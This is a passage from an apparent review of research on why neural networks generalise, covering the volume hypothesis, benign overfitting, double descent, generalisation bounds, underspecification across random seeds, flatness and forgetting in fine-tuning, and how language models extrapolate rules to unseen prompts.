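| Small colour images | 2,500 | 43,604 | Better |
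| Electrical property of polymers | About 450 | 38,501 | Slightly better or equal |

For the digits, typical solutions with a training loss of 0.04 had about 76% test accuracy, compared with 68% for SGD. To check the estimate, Yang and colleagues ran an ordinary simulation of the same network at a low temperature, which lets the weights wander while keeping the loss low. Even when they counted only moments with a training loss between 0.04 and 0.041, test accuracy rose over time, as it should if the weights were drifting into the region with the most volume. An earlier study, *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022), found high test accuracy in the largest-volume solutions of a small network on spiral data, and the accuracy rose with depth.

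These results support a stronger claim than the volume hypothesis, because typical solutions did better than trained ones. But the networks were small. The digit classifier had only 362 weights, which leaves little spare capacity, and the trained networks' score of 68% was low. When Yang and colleagues widened a network with two hidden layers from 30 to 1,000 neurons per layer, typical solutions' advantage over trained ones shrank and then disappeared. They used Adam for this comparison because SGD did much worse. The advantage was also larger in narrower networks on house prices, digits and polymers.

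### Counting binary networks

*Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) suggests that the amount of data explains the conflict between these results. Peleg and Hein used at most 32 examples, while most of the experiments by Yang and colleagues used hundreds or thousands. Pakman and colleagues therefore studied the same networks with 30, 300 and 600 training images from MNIST and from Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures.

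They restricted every weight to +1 or −1, so a network with N weights has 2^N possible settings. Their base network had one convolutional layer, two fully connected layers and 75,958 weights. A deeper version had a second convolutional layer and 76,282 weights, and a wider one had 151,862. They wanted to estimate g(A, Q), the number of settings that classify A training images and Q test images correctly. When A is the total number of training images, the value of Q with the largest g is the test score that guess and check would most probably give.

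Trying all the settings is impossible, and random draws would almost never fit 600 images in ten classes. The researchers instead used the Wang–Landau algorithm, which walks through the settings and corrects its estimate of g as it goes. It starts with g = 1 for every pair (A, Q), an empty tally of visits, and a factor f of about 2.718. It then repeats these steps:

1. Flip the signs of a few random weights, here between three and nine, and compute the new pair (A′, Q′).
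2. Accept the change with probability g(A, Q)/g(A′, Q′), or always if this ratio is above 1. Otherwise keep the old weights.
3. Multiply g for the current pair by f, and add one visit to its tally.
4. When all pairs have had a similar number of visits, clear the tally and replace f with its square root.

At first the walk mostly visits the most common kinds of network. Each visit to a kind raises its g, which makes the next move there less likely to be accepted and pushes the walk towards rarer kinds. If the estimates were exactly right, the walk would spend equal time on every pair, because a move to a pair with 1,000 times as many settings would be accepted only one time in 1,000. Reducing f makes the corrections to g smaller. Pakman and colleagues stopped when ln f had fallen from 1 to 2^(−17), about 0.000008.

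To save time, they ran four or six walks in parallel on overlapping ranges of accuracy and let neighbouring walks swap networks. They counted only networks that made at most five training errors and whose test accuracy fell in a band around the peak. The runs with 300 or 600 images still took between 274 and 645 hours each.

For comparison, they trained the same binary networks with gradients. This method keeps a real-valued copy of each weight, uses only its sign to compute the output, and updates the copy with Adam. The table shows the trained networks' lead in test accuracy over the most common random ones, in percentage points. "Full batch" means each step used the whole training set, and "small batches" means each step used a random part of it.

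| Images and network | Full batch: 30 examples | 300 | 600 | Small batches: 30 examples | 300 | 600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 30.2 | 16.6 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 11.7 | 6.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 25.7 | 8.3 | 12.6 | 16.7 | 6.5 | 7.1 |
| MNIST, wider | 28.6 | 15.4 | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14.9 | 10.2 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 27.1 | 14.4 | 9.1 | 24.6 | 7.3 | 8.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 21.2 | 11.3 | 5.4 | 17.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
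| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 27.8 | 15.5 | 11.5 | 25.6 | 14.9 | 11.7 |

All twelve gaps are smaller with 600 examples than with 30. For the base network on MNIST, the accuracy of random solutions rose from 28.5% to 75.0%, while that of full-batch training rose from 58.7% to 88.5%. The test accuracies of random solutions also clustered more tightly around the peak. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias is essential when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

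The trend is less clear between 300 and 600 examples, where four of the twelve gaps widened, though by amounts within the variation between training runs. None of the gaps closed. A gap in percentage points also tends to shrink when both methods approach 100% accuracy, so it helps to compare error rates too. By this measure, the advantage of training grew on MNIST with the base network, where random solutions made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST it fell, from 1.7 times to 1.4 times.

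The amount of data also cannot fully explain the earlier conflict. Yang and colleagues found that typical solutions generalised better than SGD solutions with only 40 training points, while Peleg and Hein found the reverse with 32 images. But Yang and colleagues used tiny networks for that task. In four other tasks, the advantage of typical solutions was smaller in wider networks, though it disappeared in only one task. Width is therefore at least as plausible an explanation as data. The binary networks do not fit this pattern neatly, though, because random solutions were more accurate in the wider version than in the base version in five of six comparisons, and nearly as accurate in the other.

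Binary weights make the counting possible, but they remove some of the differences between networks that gradient descent normally selects on. All binary networks of one size have the same norm, so a preference for small weights cannot favour one finished network over another. Training that uses only the signs of the weights may also be less effective than ordinary training, in which case the gap for ordinary networks could be larger. The experiments also used only 600 images, 1% of the MNIST training set, so they cannot show whether the gap would vanish, level off or widen with the full set.

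Pakman and colleagues also object to treating volume as a basic explanation. Whether a solution that fits the training data generalises depends on the true function, so volume alone can't make a network generalise on every problem. They think good solutions occupy a large volume because of the bias towards simple functions, and this bias can be defined without reference to test data.

### The chance of drawing a trained language model

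No one could run guess and check on a language model. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) estimates the chance of drawing the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights, from the distribution of its starting weights. A draw counted if it landed in the region around the trained weights where the model's predictions differ from the original's by at most 0.01 nats. A difference of that size would raise the loss by about 0.01 on text that followed the original model's predictions. The estimated chance is one in 10^360,000,000.

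To get this number, Scherlis and Belrose measured distances in random directions, as Fan and colleagues did, but stopped where the predictions changed too much. Random sampling nearly always misses the few very long directions that account for most of the volume, so the simple version of this method underestimates the volume by millions of orders of magnitude. Sampling flatter directions more often raised the estimate, but they do not know how close it is to the truth. The estimate amounts to about 39 bits per weight, more than the 32 bits that computers commonly use to store one. Either the trained weights lie far from the values that the starting distribution favours, or the volume estimate is still much too low.

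The figure also covers only one region. Guess and check could succeed by landing in any other region whose models predict text equally well. Reordering the neurons adds relatively few such regions, since a layer of 1,000 neurons has about 10^2,568 orderings, but nobody knows how many different functions would predict text equally well. In any case, the volume hypothesis concerns relative volumes, so good models could fill most of the volume that fits the training data even if the chance of drawing one is tiny.

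Scherlis and Belrose trained two image classifiers with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10 to compare volumes. One had an extra term in its loss that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. It still reached a low training loss, but it generalised worse than the other classifier and the region around it was smaller. This is consistent with the volume hypothesis but does not establish it, because many small regions can have a larger total volume than a few big ones.

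Scherlis and Belrose doubt the strongest version of the hypothesis, in which training draws fitting solutions exactly in proportion to their probability. Even near a simple minimum, gradient descent settles much faster along steep directions than flat ones, so the weights do not spread out as that version requires. They find it more plausible that the chance of reaching a whole region is proportional to its volume. To test this, they propose estimating what share of starting weights leads to each trained behaviour.

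## How much of generalisation does the selection of solutions explain?

The selection of solutions explains when linear models generalise and when they don't, but researchers have only parts of such an explanation for deep networks.

A full explanation must predict which fitting solution training reaches, and prove or measure that this solution does well on the data in question. It must also show that training could have reached fitting solutions that do worse, because otherwise the selection made no difference.

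Most accounts so far do only part of this. The margin theorem for deeper networks narrows the endpoint of training to stationary points, but the known guarantees for large margins may be too loose for realistic amounts of data. The experiments with chaotic tanh networks showed that a different bias leads to worse solutions, but they predicted only the complexity of the learned functions.

Rudoler and colleagues estimate the bias from training itself when no theorem describes it. They fit a penalty to the gradients that remain when training ends, then retrain the network with that penalty in place of whatever caused the bias. If the weights come out the same, the penalty predicts which solution training selects, though not whether that solution generalises. They used the method on dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, and described its effect in deep networks as a penalty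 on squared weights.

### Benign overfitting

Overfitting is benign when a model fits noisy training outputs exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible. In *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019) worked out when this happens for the minimum-norm solution, which gradient descent reaches when it starts from zero weights.

Each training output is the true rule's output plus some noise. The minimum-norm solution depends linearly on the training outputs, so it is the sum of the minimum-norm fit to the noise-free outputs and the minimum-norm fit to the noise. Overfitting is benign if the first fit is close to the true rule and the second hardly changes predictions on new inputs.

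Suppose a model has 10,000 weights and 100 training examples, and its inputs are independent and normally distributed. One input has variance 1, and the true output equals it. The other 9,999 have variance 0.0001 and don't affect the output. The noise in the outputs has variance 1.

If noise raises one training output by 1, the model must raise its own output by 1 to fit that example. It can do this by adding the value of each weak input to that input's weight, because the squares of the example's weak inputs add up to about 1. On a new input, this correction changes the output by a sum of 9,999 tiny products with random signs. These mostly cancel, leaving a change of about 0.01, up or down. The corrections for all 100 examples together change the output by about 0.1, which adds 0.01 to the squared error.

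The weak inputs also act like weight decay on the strong one. *Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (2024) describes this as a penalty proportional to the sum of the weak inputs' variances. That sum is about 1 here, so the strong input's weight shrinks only to about 100/101 of its true value. Estimating that weight from 100 noisy examples adds another 0.01 to the squared error. The model fits all the noise, yet its excess error, the squared error beyond that of the true rule, is only about 0.02.

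Other solutions that fit the same data do much worse. If the starting weights are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, training leaves them almost unchanged in the weak directions, and the excess error rises to about 1, as high as that of a model that always predicts zero. In this example, the choice of solution accounts for nearly all of the model's success.

For the general condition, let λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along perpendicular directions, which are the eigenvalues of their covariance matrix. Leave out the k largest and define

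r_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …) / λ_{k+1}

R_k = (λ_{k+1} + λ_{k+2} + …)² / (λ²_{k+1} + λ²_{k+2} + …).

Both are ways of counting the remaining directions, and both give the actual number if the remaining variances are equal. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a certain constant times the number of examples n. If k* is small enough compared with n, Bartlett and colleagues proved that the noise adds an expected error of

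noise variance × (k*/n + n/R_{k*}),

up to constant factors. The first term is the cost of estimating the strong directions, and the second is what remains after the weak directions have absorbed the noise. In the example, k* is 1 and R₁ is 9,999, so the terms are 0.01 each. The signal survives if r₀ is small compared with n, and here r₀ is about 2.

### When the minimum-norm solution fails

If each direction has half the variance of the one before, r_k is 2 for every k and never reaches a multiple of n. There are then too few weak directions of similar variance to absorb the noise, and the excess error stays above a fixed fraction of the noise variance however much data there is.

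With infinitely many directions and a fixed covariance, benign overfitting requires variances that fall barely fast enough for their sum to be finite. For example, the kth variance can be 1/(k·ln²(k + 1)) but not 1/k². Bartlett and colleagues think benign overfitting more typically occurs when inputs have a very large but finite number of directions, where the variances can fall much more slowly.

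Inputs with equal variance can cause a different failure. The table gives the average excess error with 100 training examples when the signal and the noise both have variance 1. In the middle column, the inputs have equal variance and the true rule uses all of them. The right-hand column has one strong input and many weak ones, as in the example above.

| Number of weights | Equal variances | One strong input, the rest weak |
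|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 11 | 11 |
| 200 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 1.0 | 0.12 |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 0.02 |

With equal variances and 10,000 weights, the noise does almost no harm. But the minimum-norm solution retains only about 1% of the true weights, so it predicts nearly zero for every new input. *An Agnostic View on the Cost of Overfitting in (Kernel) Ridge Regression* (2023) makes the general point that an exact fit can be nearly as good as a fit with the best-tuned penalty, even when neither can learn the target.

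### Double descent

The table also shows double descent, a pattern in which test error falls as a model gets larger, rises to a peak where the model can only just fit its training data, then falls again. (The first fall is missing here because even the smallest models can express the true rule.)

With exactly 100 weights, only one solution fits 100 examples, so inductive bias cannot affect which one is chosen. That solution has to reproduce the noise, however large the weights must be. The training inputs usually happen to vary very little in some direction, and the model needs huge weights along it to produce the required outputs. New inputs vary more in that direction, so the huge weights make the predictions very inaccurate. Adding more weights allows other solutions that fit the examples, including some with much smaller norms.

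The same picture therefore explains the peak and the second fall, and the middle column shows why the second fall needn't lead to good predictions. Wilson traces reports of double descent to at least 1989 and reproduces it in a linear model and in a deep image network as its layers get wider. *Understanding the Double Descent Phenomenon in Deep Learning* (2024) cites later work in which any number of peaks can occur, depending on how the data interact with the learner's bias.

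Bartlett and colleagues do not claim to have explained deep networks. Their theorem assumes that the inputs are built from independent random variables. Even a very wide network that behaves like a fixed kernel breaks this assumption, because the network's gradients take the place of the inputs and are not built that way.

### An obstacle for uniform bounds

Many later guarantees, like those based on VC dimension, rely on uniform convergence. They bound the gap between training error and true error for a whole class of functions at once. After the random-label experiment, theorists tried to shrink the class to functions that training reaches, for example by limiting how far the weights move from their starting values.

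Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, found that generalisation bounds based on uniform convergence can get worse with more data. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, updating the weights after every image. With ten times as many images, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds rose by a factor of about 4.8, partly because the weights moved further. The bounds behaved better with larger batches.

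They then used a linear classifier to prove that the problem can be more fundamental. A few of its inputs indicate the class, and the rest, which far outnumber the training examples, are random noise. After one pass through the data from zero weights, the informative inputs add 4 to the score of every example. The noise inputs add about 32 to the score of each training example, because the weights now contain a copy of that example's noise, but almost nothing to the score of a new example. Training examples therefore score about 36 and new ones about 4, which is still enough for the classifier to get nearly all the new ones right.

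Reversing the sign of all the noise in the training set changes the scores to about 4 − 32 = −28, so the classifier gets every example in the reversed set wrong. Because the noise is symmetric, the reversed set is exactly as likely as the original. A uniform bound may leave out a small share of unlucky training sets, but it can't leave out all the reversed ones. It must therefore allow for a gap of nearly 100 percentage points between training error and true error, even if the class contains only classifiers that training returns, all with a tiny true error.

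A ReLU network with 100,000 hidden neurons had the same weakness. It was trained to distinguish points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other, and it classified new points well. When Nagarajan and Kolter moved each training point straight across to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified all the moved points. They conjecture that training finds a boundary that is simple overall but has tiny ripples around the training examples. This resembles benign overfitting, where the part of the solution that fits the noise is also large on the training set and negligible elsewhere.

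Their result does not rule out uniform bounds for networks trained with weight decay. *Uniform Convergence of Interpolators* (2021) partly avoids the problem for linear regression, using a bound that covers only solutions that fit the given training set. A solution that fails on the reversed set doesn't fit that set, so the bound no longer has to cover that case. The narrower bound recovers the guarantee of benign overfitting.

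### What compression bounds guarantee

The bounds that give useful numbers for large networks belong to the family mentioned at the start, which assigns a large prior probability P(h) to functions with short descriptions. PAC-Bayes bounds extend this to a distribution Q over solutions by replacing ln(1/P(h)) with the divergence KL(Q‖P). If Q is the prior restricted to a region of weight space, this divergence is ln(1/p), where p is the region's prior probability. Flat solutions get better guarantees because they lie in larger regions of good solutions, which makes p larger and the divergence smaller.

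Wilson cites a 2022 bound by Sanae Lotfi and colleagues that guarantees with 95% confidence that a network with millions of weights has an error of at most 16.6% on CIFAR-10. Testing the network on 10,000 unseen images would give a much tighter guarantee, about 1.2 percentage points above its test error. But the 2022 bound uses only the training data and the size of the compressed network, so it links good generalisation to compressibility.

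*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) points out that most such guarantees cover a compressed or randomised version of the network and may not hold for the original. In Nagarajan and Kolter's linear example, deleting the weights on the noise inputs leaves a small classifier with a good guarantee, but they prove that no uniform bound can extend this guarantee to the full classifier.

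Generalisation bounds are harder to apply to language models because these models have hundreds of times more weights than training documents. According to *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025), bounds that treat each document as one example require compressing the model more than 100-fold, which ruins its performance. Other bounds count each token (a word or piece of a word) as an example.

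*Requential Coding* (Qiu, Finzi and colleagues, 2026) gives the strongest generalisation guarantees so far for models with billions of weights. The method compresses the training process instead of the finished weights, using a "teacher" model trained on real text and a "student" that starts from known weights. At each step, the student generates a list of candidate training batches from a known random seed. A selection rule picks one for the student to train on, so that the chosen batches are distributed like the teacher's output. Anyone who knows the seed can rebuild the student from the chosen batches' positions in these lists.

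Recording a position takes few bits if the two models nearly agree. For example, a batch that is eight times as likely under the teacher as under the student takes roughly three bits. The total number of bits does not depend directly on the number of weights. For models trained with the best balance of model size and data, it is about 1 bit per weight, compared with 4 bits per weight in the best previous bounds.

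The simple bound from the first section gives a rough idea of the difference between 1 and 4 bits per weight. With 20 training tokens per weight, treated as independent examples, 1 bit per weight guarantees that the true rate of next-token errors is at most about 13 percentage points above the training rate, and 4 bits guarantees at most about 26. Qiu and colleagues find that their guarantee gets tighter as models grow, because larger models compress better relative to the amount of training data. Their guarantee strictly applies only to the student, whose loss stays close to the teacher's.

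*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by counting features instead of bits. If a model's predictions depend mainly on P features out of a list of m, the complexity term is at most P·ln(2.718·m/P).

These bounds are good evidence that the trained solutions are simple enough to generalise. But they do not explain why training reaches such solutions. They also do not show that other solutions that fit the data would do worse, because a network that compresses badly might still generalise.

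### The argument that older theory is enough

Wilson argues that these effects never required a new theory. A polynomial of degree 150 can be fitted with a heavier penalty on the coefficients of higher powers. It then fits data from a straight line with a nearly straight line, but it can also fit pure noise exactly. A Gaussian process, which is a kernel method, can perfectly fit a version of CIFAR-10 in which some labels are wrong and still make reasonable predictions. Both models are very flexible and have a soft preference for simple functions, and Wilson thinks large neural networks work the same way.

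This is a convincing argument that neither benign overfitting nor double descent is peculiar to neural networks. Wilson's further claim, that good generalisation does not need the optimiser's bias, is weaker. It relies partly on the guess-and-check results of Chiang and colleagues, but in the later counts of binary networks, trained solutions still generalised better, though their advantage shrank with more data.

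The objection that "the bias suits the data" merely restates the fact that networks generalise seems too harsh, because compressibility can be measured without test data and separates networks that learned true labels from networks that memorised random ones. But the explanation is incomplete. Wilson calls it an open question why larger networks have a stronger bias towards compressible solutions. This bias also helps only if real data tend to have short descriptions, which no theory of training can show. The linear theory is less open to the objection because its condition on the covariance can be checked before training.

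### Learning a rule and its exceptions

In the examples of benign overfitting, memorising noise is harmless but useless, but some tasks require memorisation. A language model has to learn that "jump" becomes "jumped" but also that "go" becomes "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies a simple version of this problem. Each input is a list of random numbers. A linear rule determines most of the training labels, but a fraction ε are random and stand for isolated facts. The learner has to apply the rule to new inputs and also remember the facts, without being told which labels are random.

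They solve this model for kernel methods in the limit of very many examples and input numbers. Only two properties of the kernel matter in that limit: the strength μ₁ of its linear part, which can learn the rule, and the strength μ⋆ of its non-linear part, which can store facts. With squared error and an explicit penalty of strength λ, the kernel learns the rule best when

λ + μ⋆² = μ₁²·(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1),

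or with λ as close to zero as possible if μ⋆² alone exceeds the right-hand side. The non-linear part therefore does the same job as an explicit penalty, much as the weak inputs did in the regression example.

If 10% of the labels are random, a kernel with μ⋆² about 0.94 times μ₁² needs no explicit penalty to memorise every fact and learn the rule as well as any kernel can with this loss. If μ⋆ is smaller, learning the rule best requires an explicit penalty, which prevents the model from memorising some facts. The model still memorises all the facts if μ⋆ is larger, but it learns the rule less well. With about 2.2 training examples per input dimension, the best kernels get 20.8% of new cases wrong, compared with 20.1% for the best possible method. Eventually, 100 times as much data cuts the kernels' error only tenfold, while the best possible method's error falls a hundredfold.

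Farné and colleagues also tested networks that learn their own features. They trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, using a training set in which a fifth of the photographs were of cars with random labels. They then froze each network's features and refitted its last layer with penalties of different strengths. With random features, the network refitted with the penalty that gave the best accuracy on new cats and dogs no longer fit many of the car labels. With features learned by a four-layer network, the network refitted with the best penalty still fit every car label. They do not know how training produces such features, and the experiment does not show that the extra layers are the cause.

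## What decides a language model's behaviour when even its test loss leaves it open?

Two language models can predict held-out text equally well and still behave differently on unusual prompts or after further training. The test loss is an average over text like the training text, so it hardly depends on cases that such text rarely or never contains. A model's behaviour in those cases comes from its inductive bias and can change with the random seed alone.

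### Changing only the random seed

A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many different models that do equally well on held-out data. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, looked for such models by training the same networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and other random choices. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs designed to check one particular behaviour. Fifty image classifiers trained on ImageNet gave these results.

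| Test images | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between seeds, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 75.9% | 0.1 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 |

With 50,000 test images, chance alone would spread the scores on pixelated images by only about 0.2 points. Accuracy on unaltered images did not predict which networks were most accurate on altered ones.

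The same happened with BERT, an early language model. D'Amour and colleagues pre-trained it five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times to work out which noun a pronoun refers to. All 100 models scored between 96.0% and 96.5%. The stress test used sentences whose wording determined whether the pronoun referred to a profession or to someone else. The correlation between a model's answers and the real share of women in each profession ranged from 0.26 to 0.51 across the models, and models from the same pre-training run tended to have similar values.

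The models' accuracy was almost unrelated to how much they relied on gender stereotypes, so the training data allowed accurate models that relied on them less.

Looped transformers, which apply the same layers many times, are a more recent example. *Stabilizing Extrapolation in Looped Transformers via Learned Stochastic Stopping* (2026) describes training them to add binary numbers. The best runs stayed accurate on much longer numbers than those in training, but accuracy on long numbers had a standard deviation of 8.7 or 12.2 percentage points between runs, depending on the number of loops. The standard deviation for ordinary transformers was under 1 point because they all did badly.

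### Equal loss on text from a known source

In these experiments, nobody knew the best possible score, so a better model might have done well on both tests. Liu and colleagues removed this doubt by generating text from sources whose probabilities they knew. Their models had to fill in a hidden word from the rest of the sentence. Knowing the source, the researchers could calculate the lowest loss any model can reach and generate as much text as they needed.

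One source was a random grammar, whose lowest possible loss was 3.196. Another was a hidden Markov model, in which each word depends on an unobserved state that changes from word to word. The most realistic was OPT, an existing language model, restricted to its 2,000 most common tokens. After pre-training, the researchers tested the models on a downstream task, such as identifying which grammatical symbol had produced part of a sentence. In most tests they froze the network and trained only a linear classifier on its internal activations.

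They found three ways to change downstream accuracy while the pre-training loss stayed almost the same:

- Continuing to train after the loss had stopped falling raised accuracy.
- Larger models did better than smaller ones, by 6.9 percentage points on the grammar, 4.5 on the hidden Markov model and 2.0 on the OPT text.
- Adding a training objective designed to spoil downstream performance lowered accuracy without raising the pre-training loss much.

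The table shows the effect of the spoiling objective on a transformer with 235 million weights, for two tasks on the grammar.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Accuracy on task A | Accuracy on task B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9% | 49.2% |
| Training with the spoiling objective | 3.206 | 83.1% | 42.3% |
| Look-up table | 3.196 | 71.2% | 39.7% |

The look-up table is a hypothetical model whose internal activations are the correct probabilities for the hidden word. It has the best possible loss and the worst downstream accuracy. Ordinary training therefore produces useful internal features that correct predictions don't require.

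### Why flatness might matter

Liu and colleagues explain these differences by flatness, measured by the trace of the Hessian. As described earlier, label noise makes the weights drift towards solutions with a smaller trace. Text has a similar effect without added noise. Even a perfect model can't predict the hidden word with certainty, so random batches keep moving the weights. At the lowest possible loss, the covariance of the gradient noise from these batches equals the Hessian, and they proved that SGD with small steps then drifts towards a smaller trace.

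The measurements fit this account. On a third grammar task, the ordinary model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, compared with 19.3 and 50.2% for the spoiled model. The trace also fell as training continued at constant loss. However, the theorem covers SGD and the experiments used AdamW, so the results are suggestive but don't test the theorem directly.

Comparing models of different sizes is harder because they don't have the same weights. Liu and colleagues therefore treated each small transformer as one possible setting of a larger one's weights. Copying a small network's neurons, with suitable rescaling, gives a larger network that computes the same function. The trace also stays the same for most of the weights, though layer normalisation complicates the rest. Training the large network could have ended at this copy, but it ended at a flatter solution with an equally good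 loss. On the grammar, as model size increased, the trace fell from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rose from 40.4% to 50.5%.

They proved that flatness leads to better features in one simple case. Each sentence contains equal numbers of opening and closing brackets, and a one-layer transformer has to predict whether a hidden bracket is opening or closing. Among the visible brackets, the number of closing ones minus the number of opening ones is 1 if the hidden bracket is opening and −1 if it is closing. The network can compute this difference with two neurons. It can also produce the same answers with many random neurons whose contributions largely cancel, for example by computing 1 as 5 − 4. This cancellation makes the output more sensitive to the weights, which increases the trace.

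The flattest solution therefore computes the true difference. The downstream task is to compute this difference for arbitrary strings of brackets, where it can be much larger than 1. A model that starts from the flattest solution's features can learn to do this perfectly from n labelled examples, with probability at least 1 − 2^(−n).

### Tests on real text

Later studies on real text support part of this account. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared AdamW with SAM, the method that looks for flat minima. They fine-tuned each pre-trained model on new data and measured how much its loss on the original kind of text rose. Near a minimum, this increase is approximately

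½ × (distance moved)² × (curvature in that direction).

If fine-tuning moves the weights by 0.1, the loss rises by 0.1 when the curvature is 20 and by 0.5 when it is 100.

In models with 60 million weights, fine-tuning on computer code raised the pre-training loss by about 0.5 after pre-training with AdamW and 0.1 after pre-training with SAM, when both reached the same loss on the code. SAM models also forgot less than AdamW models with equal pre-training loss, so their advantage did not come from stopping pre-training earlier. The curvature in the direction of fine-tuning was lower after SAM, although the curvature formula usually overestimated the actual increase in loss.

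They then applied SAM to the last stage of training of OLMo-2-1B, a model with about a billion weights. Before fine-tuning, the SAM version scored 42.9 on a set of benchmarks and the standard version scored 43.2. After fine-tuning on mathematics problems from the MetaMath dataset, the SAM version had lost 31% less performance than the standard version. SAM showed no such benefit after fine-tuning on a music dataset.

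A model with a higher pre-training loss can even do better after fine-tuning. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports that OLMo-2-1B had a pre-training loss of 2.6088 with a weight decay of 0.1, 2.6208 with 0.3 and 2.7064 with 1.0. After fine-tuning, the models trained with 0.3 and 1.0 did noticeably better on reasoning tasks than the one trained with 0.1.

Flatness seems less useful for predicting how well a model learns the new task. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured the trace in 224 fine-tuning runs on four commercial tasks. In pairs of runs with nearly equal loss, the flatter run scored better 57% to 77% of the time, depending on the model and method, but the trace did not reliably rank the runs overall. The trace was more closely related to how well models still followed general instructions.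 Across eight models fine-tuned with AdamW or Muon, the rank correlation with instruction-following was −0.71 for the trace and −0.36 for the loss. This is consistent with flat models forgetting less, though eight models are too few to confirm it.

The claim that longer training helps has not held in ordinary pre-training. *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune* (2025) found that longer pre-training can make later fine-tuning worse, and Watts and colleagues saw the same with AdamW. *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature* (2026) found that sharpness, estimated from the smallest step that raises the loss, keeps rising throughout the training of models with up to 7 billion weights. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, saw the trace fall, but the two studies used different measures. It may also matter that the predicted drift towards flatness starts only after the loss has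 reached its minimum, whereas in ordinary pre-training the loss is still falling.

### Prompts that never occur

Reizinger and colleagues give a more general reason why test loss does not determine behaviour. It rests on the KL divergence, which measures how much worse a model q predicts text than the true source p:

KL(p‖q) = sum over all texts x of p(x)·ln(p(x)/q(x)).

The test loss is the entropy of the source, which no model can change, plus this divergence. A text with p(x) = 0 adds nothing to the divergence. But a language model computes next-token probabilities after any prompt, including one the source never produces. Two models can therefore both have a divergence of zero and complete such a prompt in opposite ways. This is the functional non-identifiability mentioned at the start.

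Their example is a language called aⁿbⁿ, whose strings are ab, aabb, aaabbb and so on. These follow two rules: they contain equal numbers of a's and b's, and no a follows a b. The prompt bbaab breaks the second rule, but a model can still satisfy the first by adding one more a. The researchers trained small transformers on the language and tested them on eight-letter prompts that broke the second rule. They also trained some models on extra examples that began with such prompts and either kept or broke the first rule.

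| Training | Test loss | Completions with equal numbers | Range across runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0215 | 43.7% | 34% to 63% |
| Extra examples that broke the rule | 0.0223 | 0% | 0% |
| Extra examples that kept the rule | 0.0199 | 83% | 63% to 100% |

The extra examples show that the same architecture has solutions with almost equal loss and very different behaviour, but not that ordinary training would ever reach the extremes. The 43.7% is more interesting, because nothing in the ordinary training data rewards equal numbers after such a prompt. Reizinger and colleagues attribute the figure to inductive bias.

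### Which rule survives depends on the architecture

Mészáros, Ujváry and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Extrapolation in Language Models*, extended the test to six artificial languages and five architectures. The table shows how often three of the architectures still followed one rule after a prompt had broken the other. The LSTM, an older network that reads text one token at a time, and Mamba, a newer design, both carry a memory forward.

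| Language | Rule tested | Random tokens | LSTM | Mamba | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| b's, then an even number of a's | Even number of a's | 50.0% | 100% | 95.9% | 6.7% |
| aⁿbⁿ | Equal numbers | 15.4% | 37.6% | 29.6% | 65.7% |
| Nested round and square brackets | Square brackets match | 12.7% | 54.3% | 64.4% | 98.0% |
| aⁿbⁿcⁿ | Equal numbers | 0.3% | 6.8% | 9.9% | 18.7% |

These are the best accuracies reached during training, which may be why the transformer's result on aⁿbⁿ is higher than in the earlier experiment. The transformer was best on the last three languages and worst on the first. On the first, it also usually failed on prompts that broke no rule, although its test loss of 0.039 was close to the LSTM's 0.037. Transformers are known to have trouble telling odd numbers from even ones.

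Mészáros and colleagues suggest that a preference for simple rules explains how models extrapolate. While learning aⁿbⁿ, the transformer first gave high probability to all strings with the a's before the b's, and only later narrowed these down to strings with equal numbers of each. They also describe an ideal learner that gives each explanation of the data a prior weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of its shortest description. The influence of these weights normally fades as data accumulate, but it persists for prompts that never occur, because the data never count against any of the competing completions. No computer can calculate this ideal, and the argument linking it to trained transformers is still informal.

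*Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained small transformers to predict a row of cells that switch on or off according to whether an odd number of their neighbours are on. The loss excluded every cell whose neighbours formed one particular pattern, so a network could give either answer for that pattern without changing its loss. The transformers were still able to infer the answer that fits the general rule.

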